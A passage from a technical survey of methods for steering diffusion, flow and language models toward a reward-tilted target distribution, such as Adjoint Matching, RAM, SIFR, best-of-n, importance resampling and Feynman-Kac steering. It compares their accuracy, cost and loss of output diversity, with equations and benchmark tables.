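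The biased solution produces the bad picture more often than p* does. It also changes the ratio of C to A from 5:1 to about 2.5:1, although their rewards are equal. Here the bias makes the probabilities of the good pictures more even, but it can also make them less even. If 90% of starting noises were of the first kind, a strong tilt would change the ratio of A to C from 1.8:1 to 9:1.

With a noiseless sampler, each starting noise produces exactly one image. Then Z(x₀) equals exp(r(x₁)/β), the two terms in the exponent cancel, and the best model is the reference model. Language models don't have this problem because they start from a prompt rather than random noise. Some earlier work on diffusion models corrected the bias by learning a new distribution for the starting noise, but this requires a second model.

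### The memoryless noise schedule

The bias disappears if the starting noise has no influence on the finished picture. Z(x₀) is then the same for every starting noise, V is a constant, and the solution is p*. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this by changing the amount of noise the sampler adds during training.

Diffusion and flow models allow this because the same network can sample with more or less noise. If the drift changes to compensate, the distribution of noisy pictures at each time stays the same. For a flow model that mixes noise and picture as (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁, the memoryless schedule and its drift are

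$$\sigma(t)^2 = \frac{2(1-t)}{t}, \qquad b(x,t) = 2v(x,t) - \frac{x}{t}$$

where v is the model's velocity field. The value of σ² is 198 at t = 0.01, 2 at t = 0.5 and 0.02 at t = 0.99. The huge early noise erases the starting point, and the small late noise leaves the details of the picture intact. Since σ is infinite at t = 0, the software has to shift the schedule slightly.

The original DDPM sampler for diffusion models is already memoryless when its steps are small. Most developers now prefer faster noiseless samplers, whose output is fully determined by the starting noise. They can still use these samplers after training with the memoryless schedule. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model trained this way reaches the tilted distribution under any amount of sampling noise, including none, and that no other schedule in the family allows this. In their one-dimensional demonstration,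 training with constant noise produced the wrong distributions, while training with the memoryless schedule produced the tilted one.

### Adjoint Matching

The schedule determines the objective, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues propose the Adjoint Matching algorithm to optimise it. Each round of training has three stages.

First, the current model generates pictures with memoryless noise, and the software stores the paths. Second, it calculates how a small change to each noisy picture would have affected the final reward. This quantity, g, starts as the reward gradient at the finished picture, and the algorithm carries it backwards one step at a time:

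$$g_1 = \frac{\nabla r(X_1)}{\beta}, \qquad g_{t-h} = g_t + h\,\bigl(\nabla b_{\mathrm{ref}}(X_t,t)\bigr)^{\!\top} g_t$$

Third, the algorithm trains the velocity field by least squares toward a corrected version of the reference model's:

$$v_\theta(X_t,t) \;\rightarrow\; v_{\mathrm{ref}}(X_t,t) + \frac{\sigma(t)^2}{2}\,g_t$$

The paper uses the negative of g and calls it the "lean adjoint". A full adjoint would also include how the trained model's own correction responds to changes in the noisy picture. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so leaving them out makes the targets less noisy. It also takes less computation, and the optimum is still the only point where training can converge.

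The correction gives the right answer in a one-dimensional example. Suppose each "picture" is a single number, the reference model produces a standard normal distribution, and the reward is the number itself. At β = 1, p* is a normal distribution with mean 1 and the same spread.

| Time t | σ²/2 | Sensitivity g | Correction to the velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
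| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.12 |

Later noise erases most of the early changes, so they hardly affect the result, but the factor σ²/2 compensates for this. Following the corrected velocity from start to finish without noise raises the mean from 0 to 1 and leaves the spread unchanged.

### Results under noiseless sampling

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on their own text-to-image flow model, which produces 512×512 images. They trained it on ImageReward, using 40,000 prompts per run, and evaluated three runs of each method on 1,000 other prompts. All the methods had roughly the same training time. The table gives results for images sampled without noise. ClipScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, HPSv2 is a preference model not used in training, and diversity is the average DreamSim distance. The paper multiplies the reward by λ, which is 1/β.

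| Method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 27.77 | 17.30 | 54.11 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 (λ = 1,000) | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.0004 (λ = 2,500) | 31.64 | 24.12 | 39.88 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 (λ = 12,500) | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

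DRaFT-1 lost more than half of the base model's diversity. Adjoint Matching at λ = 1,000 kept about three quarters of it and matched the prompts better, but scored lower on HPSv2. The fairest comparison is therefore at λ = 12,500, where the HPSv2 scores were nearly equal and Adjoint Matching was still about 10 points more diverse.

Adjoint Matching's lead over DRaFT-40, which backpropagates the reward gradient through 40 steps, was much smaller. At λ = 2,500 the two had almost the same HPSv2 score, and Adjoint Matching's diversity was 3.4 points higher, with standard errors of about 1.6 on each figure. It had a clearer advantage in matching the prompt. Diffusion-DPO preserved diversity mainly because it changed the base model little, and both of its quality scores were slightly below the base model's.

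Even this method loses diversity as the tilt gets stronger. Between λ = 1,000 and λ = 12,500, diversity fell by another 6 points, while ClipScore rose by only 0.24 and HPSv2 by 1.2. A correct algorithm removes the initial-value bias but also reproduces the target's concentration, which can be extreme when β is this small. The runs had a fixed length, so the table doesn't show how diverse a model would be if it fully matched such a target.

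### Reinforce Adjoint Matching

Adjoint Matching needs a reward with a gradient, stored paths and a backward pass through the reference model. Bergmeister and colleagues remove all three in Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM). They start from a property of the optimum, which is that tilting changes how likely each finished picture is but not how noise is added to it. Training can therefore generate a picture X₁ with any sampler, score it, and mix it with fresh noise ε, exactly as in pre-training. The target for the velocity is

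$$v_{\mathrm{ref}}(X_t,t) + \frac{r(X_1)}{\beta}\Bigl[(X_1-\varepsilon) - v_\theta(X_t,t)\Bigr], \qquad X_t = (1-t)\varepsilon + tX_1$$

The term in square brackets points from the model's current prediction toward the velocity that leads to this picture. In practice, the algorithm subtracts the average reward of 24 pictures for the same prompt from each picture's reward, so training moves the model toward pictures that score above the average and away from those that score below it. It reuses each picture with eight different draws of noise.

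RAM resembles AWM but is derived from the control problem rather than a likelihood bound. It does not preserve the exact tilt, because it omits a correction for the cost of future control. Estimates of that correction are too noisy or take too much computation for large image models. Bergmeister and colleagues describe the effect of this omission by considering a tilt that grows gradually from zero to full strength. The exact change in velocity is an average over all the intermediate tilts, while RAM uses only the value at full strength. The two agree when the reward is weak and in special cases such as the one-dimensional example above.

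The tilts used in practice are strong. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAM multiplies the normalised rewards by 100 or 1,000, which corresponds to a β of 0.01 or 0.001 standard deviations of reward. The agreement for weak rewards therefore gives little assurance that the trained model is close to p*.

RAM is nevertheless very efficient. Bergmeister and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters, to place objects correctly. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.97 in 270 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. When they trained the model to render text, its score on that task rose from 0.56 to 0.97, but its ImageReward score on unrelated prompts fell from 0.82 to 0.44. The paper's claim that RAM avoids reward hacking is therefore too strong for this task, although the competing methods AWM and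 DiffusionNFT had far worse ImageReward scores, at −0.85 and −0.97. The paper's main results cover reward and image quality but not diversity.

### Repeated reward-weighted fine-tuning

A simpler approach is to sample pictures from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β), and repeat the pre-training procedure on the weighted samples. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, this gives exactly p*. But the highest-reward pictures may be too rare to appear in the samples, so developers often work in rounds, sampling from the updated model each time.

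Every round then tilts a distribution that earlier rounds have already tilted. After k rounds, the distribution is

$$p_k(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/\beta}$$

which is the tilted distribution with a penalty weight of β/k. In the earlier example with answers A, B, C and D, one round at β = 1 gives the best answer 18% of the probability, and four rounds give it 86%. No setting has changed, but the target has moved from the β = 1 row of the table to the β = 0.25 row. Without a fixed anchor, the process ends with all the probability on the highest-scoring pictures.

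Liao and colleagues prove the same result for weights equal to a positive reward r, which become rᵏ after k rounds. The probability of a picture with a reward of 0.9, relative to one with a reward of 0.8, then grows by a factor of 1.125 per round, or about 360 over 50 rounds. They add that positive weights never push the model away from bad pictures. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training with only positive weights collapsed even when they limited how far the velocity could move.

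Their method, SIFR, gives below-average pictures negative weights. This alone is unstable, because the model can lower the loss without limit by making its predictions for bad pictures ever worse. SIFR therefore caps how far the velocity field may move from a reference model, and adjusts the strength of the penalty to stay within that cap. Liao and colleagues show that RAM, AWM and DiffusionNFT make equivalent updates and differ mainly in how they restrain those updates.

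SIFR's default reference is a moving average of its own recent versions. The budget therefore limits each step but not the total distance from the pre-trained model, so tilts can accumulate. RAM keeps the pre-trained model in its target throughout, although a large reward multiplier weakens that model's influence. On a 64-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, SIFR's training reward was still rising after 2,000 rounds, long after RAM and DiffusionNFT had levelled off. A method with a fixed KL penalty should stop improving once it reaches its optimum, so levelling off isn't necessarily a fault.

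SIFR's gains carried over to rewards it was not trained on. After 500 rounds of training on a mixture of three rewards, the 64-billion-parameter model's score on HPSv3, a separate preference model, had risen from 9.12 to 11.95. RAM scored 11.40. These results suggest SIFR's pictures improved, but they don't show whether the pictures for each prompt became more alike.

### Moving pictures instead of reweighting them

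The memoryless schedule adds enormous noise at the start of each path, which slows training. In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) train with a noiseless sampler instead. Without noise, any change to the model's velocity makes the KL divergence between the old and new paths infinite, so they penalise the size of that change directly. They also carry the reward gradient back through only the last few steps. On the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein, this cut the time for one update from 345 to 32 seconds. They acknowledge that their method does not produce the exact tilted distribution.

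Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, work out what such a penalty aims for. Let c(x, y) be the least control cost of steering the starting noise x to the picture y. At the optimum, each starting noise leads to the picture with the highest value of

$$r(y) - \beta\,c(x,y)$$

This objective moves each sample toward a better picture nearby, whereas the tilt changes how often the model produces each existing picture. So the objective does not preserve the reference model's proportions among equally good pictures.

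The transport penalty also affects modes differently from the tilt. In the earlier case of two equally common outputs with a reward gap of 0.1, the tilt at β = 0.001 nearly eliminates the lower-reward one. If the two outputs are modes and the transport penalty is used instead, a sample leaves the lower-reward mode only if the control cost of reaching the higher-reward one is below 100, so a distant mode can survive intact. As β approaches zero, however, every sample moves to the highest reward it can reach, and the model still collapses.

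The transport penalty also protects less against strange pictures than a KL penalty does. A KL penalty rules out anything the reference model never produces, while the transport penalty for such pictures can be finite. In the one-dimensional tests by Mammadov and colleagues, transport gained the most reward over tilting when the reward peaked where the reference model rarely produces samples. Learned rewards are also least reliable in those regions.

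Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps (WTF) trains flow maps. An ordinary flow model takes many small steps, while a flow map learns to jump between any two times in one evaluation. WTF uses these jumps to reach the finished image quickly, calculates the reward gradient there, and trains the velocity toward that gradient. The table shows results for a text-to-image model trained on HPSv2, with diversity measured as the average squared DreamSim distance.

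| Model | Steps | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.255 | 0.426 |
| WTF | 4 | 0.401 | 0.250 |
| Base model | 50 | 0.274 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 0.210 |
| WTF | 50 | 0.398 | 0.217 |

With 50 steps, WTF achieved a higher reward than Adjoint Matching at about the same diversity. It reached Adjoint Matching's best reward with 47 times less computation, not counting the computation used to make the flow map. But with four steps, it lost 41% of the base model's diversity. Some of that loss may be an improvement, because the base model's four-step pictures score lower and flaws can make pictures look more varied. The large experiments used a simplified reward gradient that the paper's optimality proof doesn't cover.

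### Few-step generators

A generator that makes a picture in one to four steps has little or no sampling path to control, whereas Flow-GRPO requires a series of random steps and Adjoint Matching requires small ones. *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) builds random versions of the generator's large steps so that policy gradients still work. Other researchers are looking for ways to reach the tilted distribution without a sampling path.

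*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* keeps the generator g frozen and changes its starting noise. If q(z) is the original noise distribution, the new one is

$$q^*(z) \propto q(z)\,e^{r(g(z))/\beta}$$

Each noise z leads to one picture, so weighting the noise by that picture's reward weights the picture by the same amount. Passing noise sampled from q* through the frozen generator therefore produces exactly p*. This also resolves the initial-value bias for a noiseless sampler, where only the starting noise can be tilted. In practice, a second flow model has to learn q*, and its training replaces the exact likelihood and KL penalty with approximations.

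In the paper's experiments with the four-step generator SANA-Sprint, direct training with Flow-GRPO raised the reward but greatly reduced both diversity and how well the images matched the prompt. The noise method achieved similar gains with less loss of either. Like p*, it can only select among images the generator already makes.

*Variational Flow Maps* (2026) also learns where to start in the noise, but it trains the generator at the same time and aims to sample from the tilted distribution in one step. Mammadov and colleagues compared it with WTF on ImageNet, using one step for each. The two had the same DreamSim diversity. WTF had the higher training reward (0.319 against 0.307), but *Variational Flow Maps* scored higher on both preference models not used in training, including ImageReward (0.860 against 0.612).

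*Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) uses maps that keep the randomness ordinary flow maps discard. From one noisy picture, these maps can sample the range of finished pictures that might follow, and estimating the tilt requires such samples. According to Mammadov and colleagues, fine-tuning with these maps produces an ordinary velocity field, so developers who want a fast generator must then distil the field into one.

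*Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* combines distillation and preference training. A slow teacher serves as the reference model, and a four-step student learns by minimising its reverse KL divergence to the tilted teacher. This is equivalent to the usual objective of maximising reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty depends on the student's density, so a third network learns to track that density as the student changes. Training compares noisy versions of the student's and teacher's images, because the clean distributions may barely overlap. Adding noise makes training feasible but changes the penalty, so the optimum is no longer exactly p*.

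*Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most general approach, FAV, which needs only samples from the generator and the reference model. FAV moves a batch of generated samples and trains the generator to reproduce the moved samples. One force pulls the samples toward those of the reference model, another pulls them toward higher reward, and a third pushes them away from one another. The target is the tilt of a slightly blurred reference distribution, and it approaches p* as the blur shrinks. On a two-dimensional problem with eight modes, FAV came closer to the tilted distribution than a policy gradient or Adjoint Matching, both of which deteriorated when the generator had only a few steps.

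Success on such a small problem does not guarantee success on images. In the noise-space paper's tests on one-step image generators, a version of FAV that uses only reward scores increased the reward little or not at all. *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026) also moves a one-step generator toward a reward-weighted target without reward gradients, but its experiments do not include text-to-image generation.

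## Sampling from the tilted distribution without retraining

A developer can also leave the reference model unchanged and apply the reward while generating each output. This avoids the side effects of training, and changing the reward or β requires no new training run. Sampling takes more computation, however, because it usually requires generating several outputs, or doing extra computation on one, for every output delivered. Verbalized Sampling also leaves the model unchanged, but it relies on the prompt and uses no reward.

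### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. Let Q(r) be the share of the reference model's outputs that score r or less. If ties are too rare to matter, y wins when one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the resulting density:

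$$p_n(y) = n\,Q(r(y))^{\,n-1}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

At n = 16, an output at the 99th percentile of reward becomes 13.8 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median 2,000 times less likely.

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln Q over the returned outputs. Under best-of-n, ln Q averages −1/n, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

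The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Researchers long treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for discrete outputs it is only an upper bound. In the earlier example with answers A, B, C and D, the formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, while the true value is 0.50. The formula's value keeps growing with n, but the true divergence cannot exceed 3.00 nats, the value for always answering D. For long texts the error is tiny. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16.

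Gui and colleagues judge best-of-n by its win rate, the chance that its output scores higher than a fresh output from the reference model. The win rate is n/(n + 1), or 94.12% at n = 16. By their formulas, no distribution with the same KL divergence can do better than 94.13%.

### How close best-of-n comes to the tilt

Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, but a different distribution, p*, is optimal for mean reward. The factor Qⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) ln Q). As *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) points out, best-of-n is therefore an exponential tilt on ln Q, which depends on an output's rank and not on the size of its reward.

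Best-of-n sampling reduces diversity. Suppose two modes are equally common and every output in the first scores 0.001 higher than every output in the second. At β = 0.1, p* keeps the modes almost equally common. Best-of-16 returns an output from the second mode only if all 16 draws come from it, which happens on average once in 65,536 requests.

The table compares best-of-4 with the tilt that has the same mean reward, 1.12, in the four-answer example.

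| Distribution | A | B | C | D | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.501 | 0.251 | 0.185 | 0.50 |
| Tilt, β = 0.69 | 0.150 | 0.384 | 0.192 | 0.273 | 0.43 |

Best-of-4 produces the worst answer less often, but it also produces the best one less often because it cannot make any answer more than four times as likely.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, found that for continuous rewards, best-of-n and tilting give the same distribution if and only if the rewards have a maximum and their shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. The matching β is then the average shortfall divided by n − 1. Normally distributed rewards do not meet this condition. Best-of-16 raises their mean by 1.77 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the base model, while a tilt achieves the same gain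 at 1.56 nats. The 0.28-nat difference is the KL divergence from best-of-16 to the tilt.

The gap can be much smaller. In random trials with more than 1,000 possible outputs, Yang and colleagues always found a divergence below 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

Theory also predicts that the divergence per token approaches zero as answers grow longer. Yang and colleagues proved this for independent tokens, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend it to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. Both results assume rewards that add up over the text and require the number of draws, n, to grow exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer would take about 22,000 draws.

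In practice, best-of-n is a mild tilt. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate β for each n, about 0.62 standard deviations of reward at n = 16 and 0.32 at n = 1,000. Some image-training methods described earlier use a β of 0.01 or less, which no realistic number of draws could match.

### Importance resampling

Importance resampling takes the size of the rewards into account. It draws n outputs, gives each the weight exp(r/β), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies this method under the name in its title and proves that

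$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p_{n,\beta}) \le \ln\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right)$$

where p_{n,β} is the distribution of the selected output and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the four-answer example, 50 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats at β = 1, but at β = 0.25 the guarantee takes about 1,400.

The reason is that a few weights come to dominate. Let A, B, C and D now stand for four kinds of story, and suppose that twenty draws give ten stories of kind A, six of B, three of C and one of D. At β = 0.25:

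| Kind | Stories drawn | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.3% |
| B | 6 | 54.6 | 9.4% |
| C | 3 | 54.6 | 4.7% |
| D | 1 | 2,981 | 85.6% |

Someone who asks for ten stories from this pool will get about nine copies of the same story. The target p* also gives kind D about 86% of the probability, but draws from p* of that kind would be different stories. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 1.4 out of 20.

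The same thing happens with real images. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, reweighted 1,024 pictures per category by an aesthetic score. With β at 0.29 standard deviations of that score, the pictures were equivalent to only about 18 independent samples.

Soft best-of-n is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each r/β and taking the highest total. In *ExpBoN*, Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026) make better use of the same draws by replacing the Gumbel noise with exponential noise. If any total reaches the highest possible reward divided by β, the selected output follows p* exactly. In the story example, each draw has a 5.8% chance of reaching that level, so at least one of twenty does so 70% of the time. In their three-answer example, the KL divergence from p* after ten draws was 0.0004 nats, compared with 0.006 for soft best-of-n.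 They warn that approaching the target faster may worsen reward over-optimisation if the reward is wrong.

### The soft value function

The methods so far score only finished outputs, so they spend most of their computation on outputs they discard. To choose well along the way, a sampler needs to know how promising each partial output is. The right measure is the soft value function:

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,s\right]$$

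Here s is a partial output, and the average is over the ways the reference model might complete it. With V, the sampler can choose each next token a with probability

$$p^*(a \mid s) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

When we multiply these probabilities along an answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the first, β ln Z, and the last, r(y). The product is therefore p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is p*(y), so a single pass would give an exact sample.

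The soft value can differ greatly from the average reward. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to start with opening X or Y. X always leads to a reward of 1. Y leads to a reward of 2 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.2.

| β | Soft value of X | Soft value of Y | Probability of Y under p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.43 | 85% |

A strong tilt favours Y for its rare excellent endings, and a sampler guided by average reward would wrongly favour X.

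Calculating V exactly requires averaging over every possible continuation. Balasundaram and Rameshwar do this for models with a short memory by working backwards from the last token, calculating one value for each context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a memory of two tokens gives ten billion contexts, so practical methods have to estimate V.

### Sequential Monte Carlo and Feynman-Kac steering

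Sequential Monte Carlo can work with an imperfect estimate, V̂. It keeps k partial outputs, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each particle with the reference model.
2. Weight each particle by exp((V̂(new) − V̂(old))/β).
3. Resample by drawing k particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

At the final step, V̂ equals the actual reward r. The weights along a complete path therefore multiply to exp(r/β), up to a constant, and errors in the intermediate estimates cancel. With enough particles, the distribution of the samples approaches p* even if the intermediate estimates are poor, but poorer estimates require more particles.

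*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) applies this to diffusion models as Feynman-Kac (FK) steering, with noisy pictures as the particles. One denoising step changes a picture very little, so the algorithm resamples only at intervals. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow models. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) also lets the particles follow an altered velocity field and computes weights that correct for the change.

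Resampling can reduce diversity within a run. It copies some particles and deletes others, and a deleted line never returns. If the effective number of particles is k_e each time, the chance that two survivors share an ancestor after m resamplings is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k_e}\right)^{m}$$

After six resamplings, this is 32% for k_e = 16, 82% for k_e = 4 and 98% for k_e = 2. Sixteen particles with very uneven weights can therefore all descend from a single earlier particle.

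How similar the pictures end up depends on when the copying happens. Pictures that share an early ancestor usually have the same composition but different details, while those that share a late one are nearly identical. If the sampler adds no noise after the copying, the copies stay identical. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only one picture, but getting sixteen different pictures may take sixteen separate runs.

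### Gradient guidance

Diffusion and flow models generate an image through small continuous changes, so the gradient of V can steer a single image as it forms. Adding a suitable multiple of this gradient to the velocity at every step would give exact samples from p*. Adjoint Matching trains a network to make this kind of correction, while guidance computes one during sampling.

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a widely used form of guidance, has the model predict the finished picture from the noisy one and uses the reward of that prediction in place of V. This introduces the same bias as ReFL's training shortcut, which is again worst in the early, noisy steps. Even without that bias, DPS would give the average reward instead of the soft value, and the two can rank options differently, as openings X and Y showed.

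DPS is also slow because each step backpropagates through the reward model, the image decoder and the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* measured 52.8 seconds and 56 GB of memory per image with the HPSv2 reward. Guidance raised the HPSv2 score from 0.283 to 0.335, but ImageReward, which it did not optimise, rose only from 0.95 to 0.96, so most of the gain was specific to HPSv2.

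### A value model stitched from two networks

The same paper, from May 2026, builds a network that estimates value directly from a noisy picture. A small layer connects the early layers of the diffusion model, which can already process noise, to the later layers of a reward model, which can already score pictures. To choose where to cut the two models, the researchers look for the diffusion features that a linear map best converts into reward-model features. They then train the connecting layer and the reward layers to predict the original reward model's score for a clean picture from a noisy version of it. Training takes about ten GPU-hours per reward for 512×512 pictures and needs no human labels.

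The stitched models lose little accuracy until the noise is heavy. HPSv3, another preference model, agreed with human choices on 85.5% of pairs from one benchmark. Its stitched version scored 84.5% at 50% of the maximum noise and 75.7% at 90%.

For guidance with HPSv2, stitching cut the time per picture to 16.5 seconds and the memory to 26 GB. ImageReward rose to 1.22, so the better gradient also improved a score the guidance did not optimize.

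In FK steering, each estimate takes little compute, so every particle can try several next steps and keep the most promising. With four particles on the Medium model, the stitched version scored 1.10 on ImageReward, compared with 0.93 for ordinary FK steering and 0.91 for best-of-n. The advantage over best-of-n did not hold on the Large model, where the stitched version scored 1.20 and best-of-n 1.24. Keeping the best of several steps is itself a small best-of-n, which pushes the samples beyond the intended tilt.

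The stitched model learns the average reward because this made training more stable. If the possible rewards are normally distributed with variance v, the soft value exceeds the average by v/(2β). The difference is small for a weak tilt but can dominate for a strong one. The main experiments measure reward and quality but not diversity.

### Semantic noising

Karczewski and colleagues take a different route and train a model once so that users can choose among a family of tilts when sampling. Let φ(x) be a list of numbers that describes the content of x, such as an embedding from the image model CLIP. During training, the model receives a noisy version of this description along with each example:

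$$\tilde z = \tau\,\phi(x) + \sqrt{\tau}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is standard normal noise and a larger τ makes the description clearer. By Bayes' rule, generating an output given that the noisy description equals a chosen vector a means sampling from

$$p(x \mid \tilde z = a) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(a\cdot\phi(x)-\frac{\tau}{2}\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\right)$$

This is an exponential tilt. If every description has the same length, the last term is constant and the reward is linear in φ(x). A user who wants the reward w · φ(x) at penalty weight β sets a = w/β. In a diffusion model that generates the description together with the picture, the sampler only needs to shift the network's inputs, so a tilted sample takes no longer than an ordinary one.

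The table shows results for an ImageNet model tilted toward the LAION aesthetic score, which is linear in the CLIP embedding. MUSIQ is an aesthetic score that does not use CLIP. Precision is the share of pictures that resemble real ones of the same category, and diversity is the average dissimilarity among 64 separately generated pictures per category.

| Method | LAION | MUSIQ | Precision | Diversity | GPU-seconds per picture |
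|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 4.71 | 4.18 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-16 | 5.41 | 4.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| DPS | 5.47 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| FK steering, 16 particles | 5.34 | 4.56 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 5.4 |
| Semantic noising, β = 0.29 | 5.37 | 4.73 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Semantic noising roughly matched best-of-16 in a sixteenth of the time. Up to this strength, its pictures also matched the exact tilt, estimated by reweighting, in LAION score and precision. The diversity figures have standard errors of about 0.03, so most of the differences in diversity are unclear. DPS reached the highest LAION score but the lowest MUSIQ score of the steered methods, which again suggests that guidance exploits features specific to its reward.

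When FK steering scored each particle by its predicted image, stronger tilts lowered the LAION score from 5.34 to 5.17 because the early predictions were unreliable. When it used the model's predicted CLIP embedding instead, it worked better than semantic noising at strong tilts. At a LAION score of about 5.8, its precision was 0.58, compared with 0.51 for semantic noising.

The method was less accurate for a molecule generator trained in the same way, which moved the desired properties only about half as far as the exact tilt would. For stronger tilts, best-of-n made the same change with less KL divergence from the untilted model, though at the strongest setting it typically needed 58 draws. The choice of φ also limits the available rewards, since any reward that is not linear or quadratic in φ has to be approximated. Some existing models need no new training. Kandinsky 2.2, for example,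 generates an embedding and then a picture from it, so shifting the inputs of the first stage is enough.

### Sampling compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute at the start and almost no extra compute afterwards. In the experiments with stitched value models, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took between 85 and 192 GPU-hours. Guided sampling could produce about 18,000 images in 85 GPU-hours, at 16.5 seconds each, so sampling methods suit small jobs and rewards that change often. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that best-of-n needs only a new reward model when preferences change.

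Developers can also train a model to reproduce the results of a sampling method. Gui and colleagues fine-tune a model on the best and worst of n samples so that a single draw imitates best-of-n. Lee and colleagues built FAV's particle updates into the network because repeating them for every picture would slow sampling.

Resampling and sequential Monte Carlo approach p* as the number of draws grows, whereas a fine-tuned network can converge to a different distribution no matter how long it trains. But selecting one of n complete outputs moves the distribution at most ln n nats of KL divergence from the reference model, or 6.9 nats for a thousand draws. Fine-tuning changes the model gradually, so outputs that were once too rare to sample can become common enough to learn from.

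An exact sampler's outputs are still as concentrated as p*, but sampling avoids the feedback that narrows a model during training, because returning an answer once does not make it more likely next time. Sampling should therefore give more diverse outputs than fine-tuning at the same reward, but Karczewski and colleagues did not compare against a fine-tuned model, so their results do not test this.

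Best-of-n also limits the damage from errors in the reward. It makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this fact to show that the expected reward-model error under best-of-n is at most n times that under the reference model. In the earlier example, answer E is nonsense with a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken reward of 3. Best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, while p* at β = 0.1 would return it 31% of the time. The same limit holds for any method that picks one of n independent draws from the reference model, but not for guidance or fine-tuning, which can create outputs that the reference model would almost never produce.

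## Changing the objective to preserve diversity

Even perfect training or sampling can only reproduce the reward-tilted target p*, so some researchers change the objective, which changes the target. They first have to decide what kind of diversity they want. The new target could reflect how human opinions are divided, give every good answer the same probability, or stay as varied as the reference model.

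### Matching the split in human preferences

Xiao and colleagues want a model to choose each option in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, a model choosing between the two should suggest coffee 70% of the time. They give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know what share of its customers prefers each, and a model that exaggerates the majority would give it the wrong shares.

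The standard target produces a different split. At β = 1, the log-ratio identity becomes

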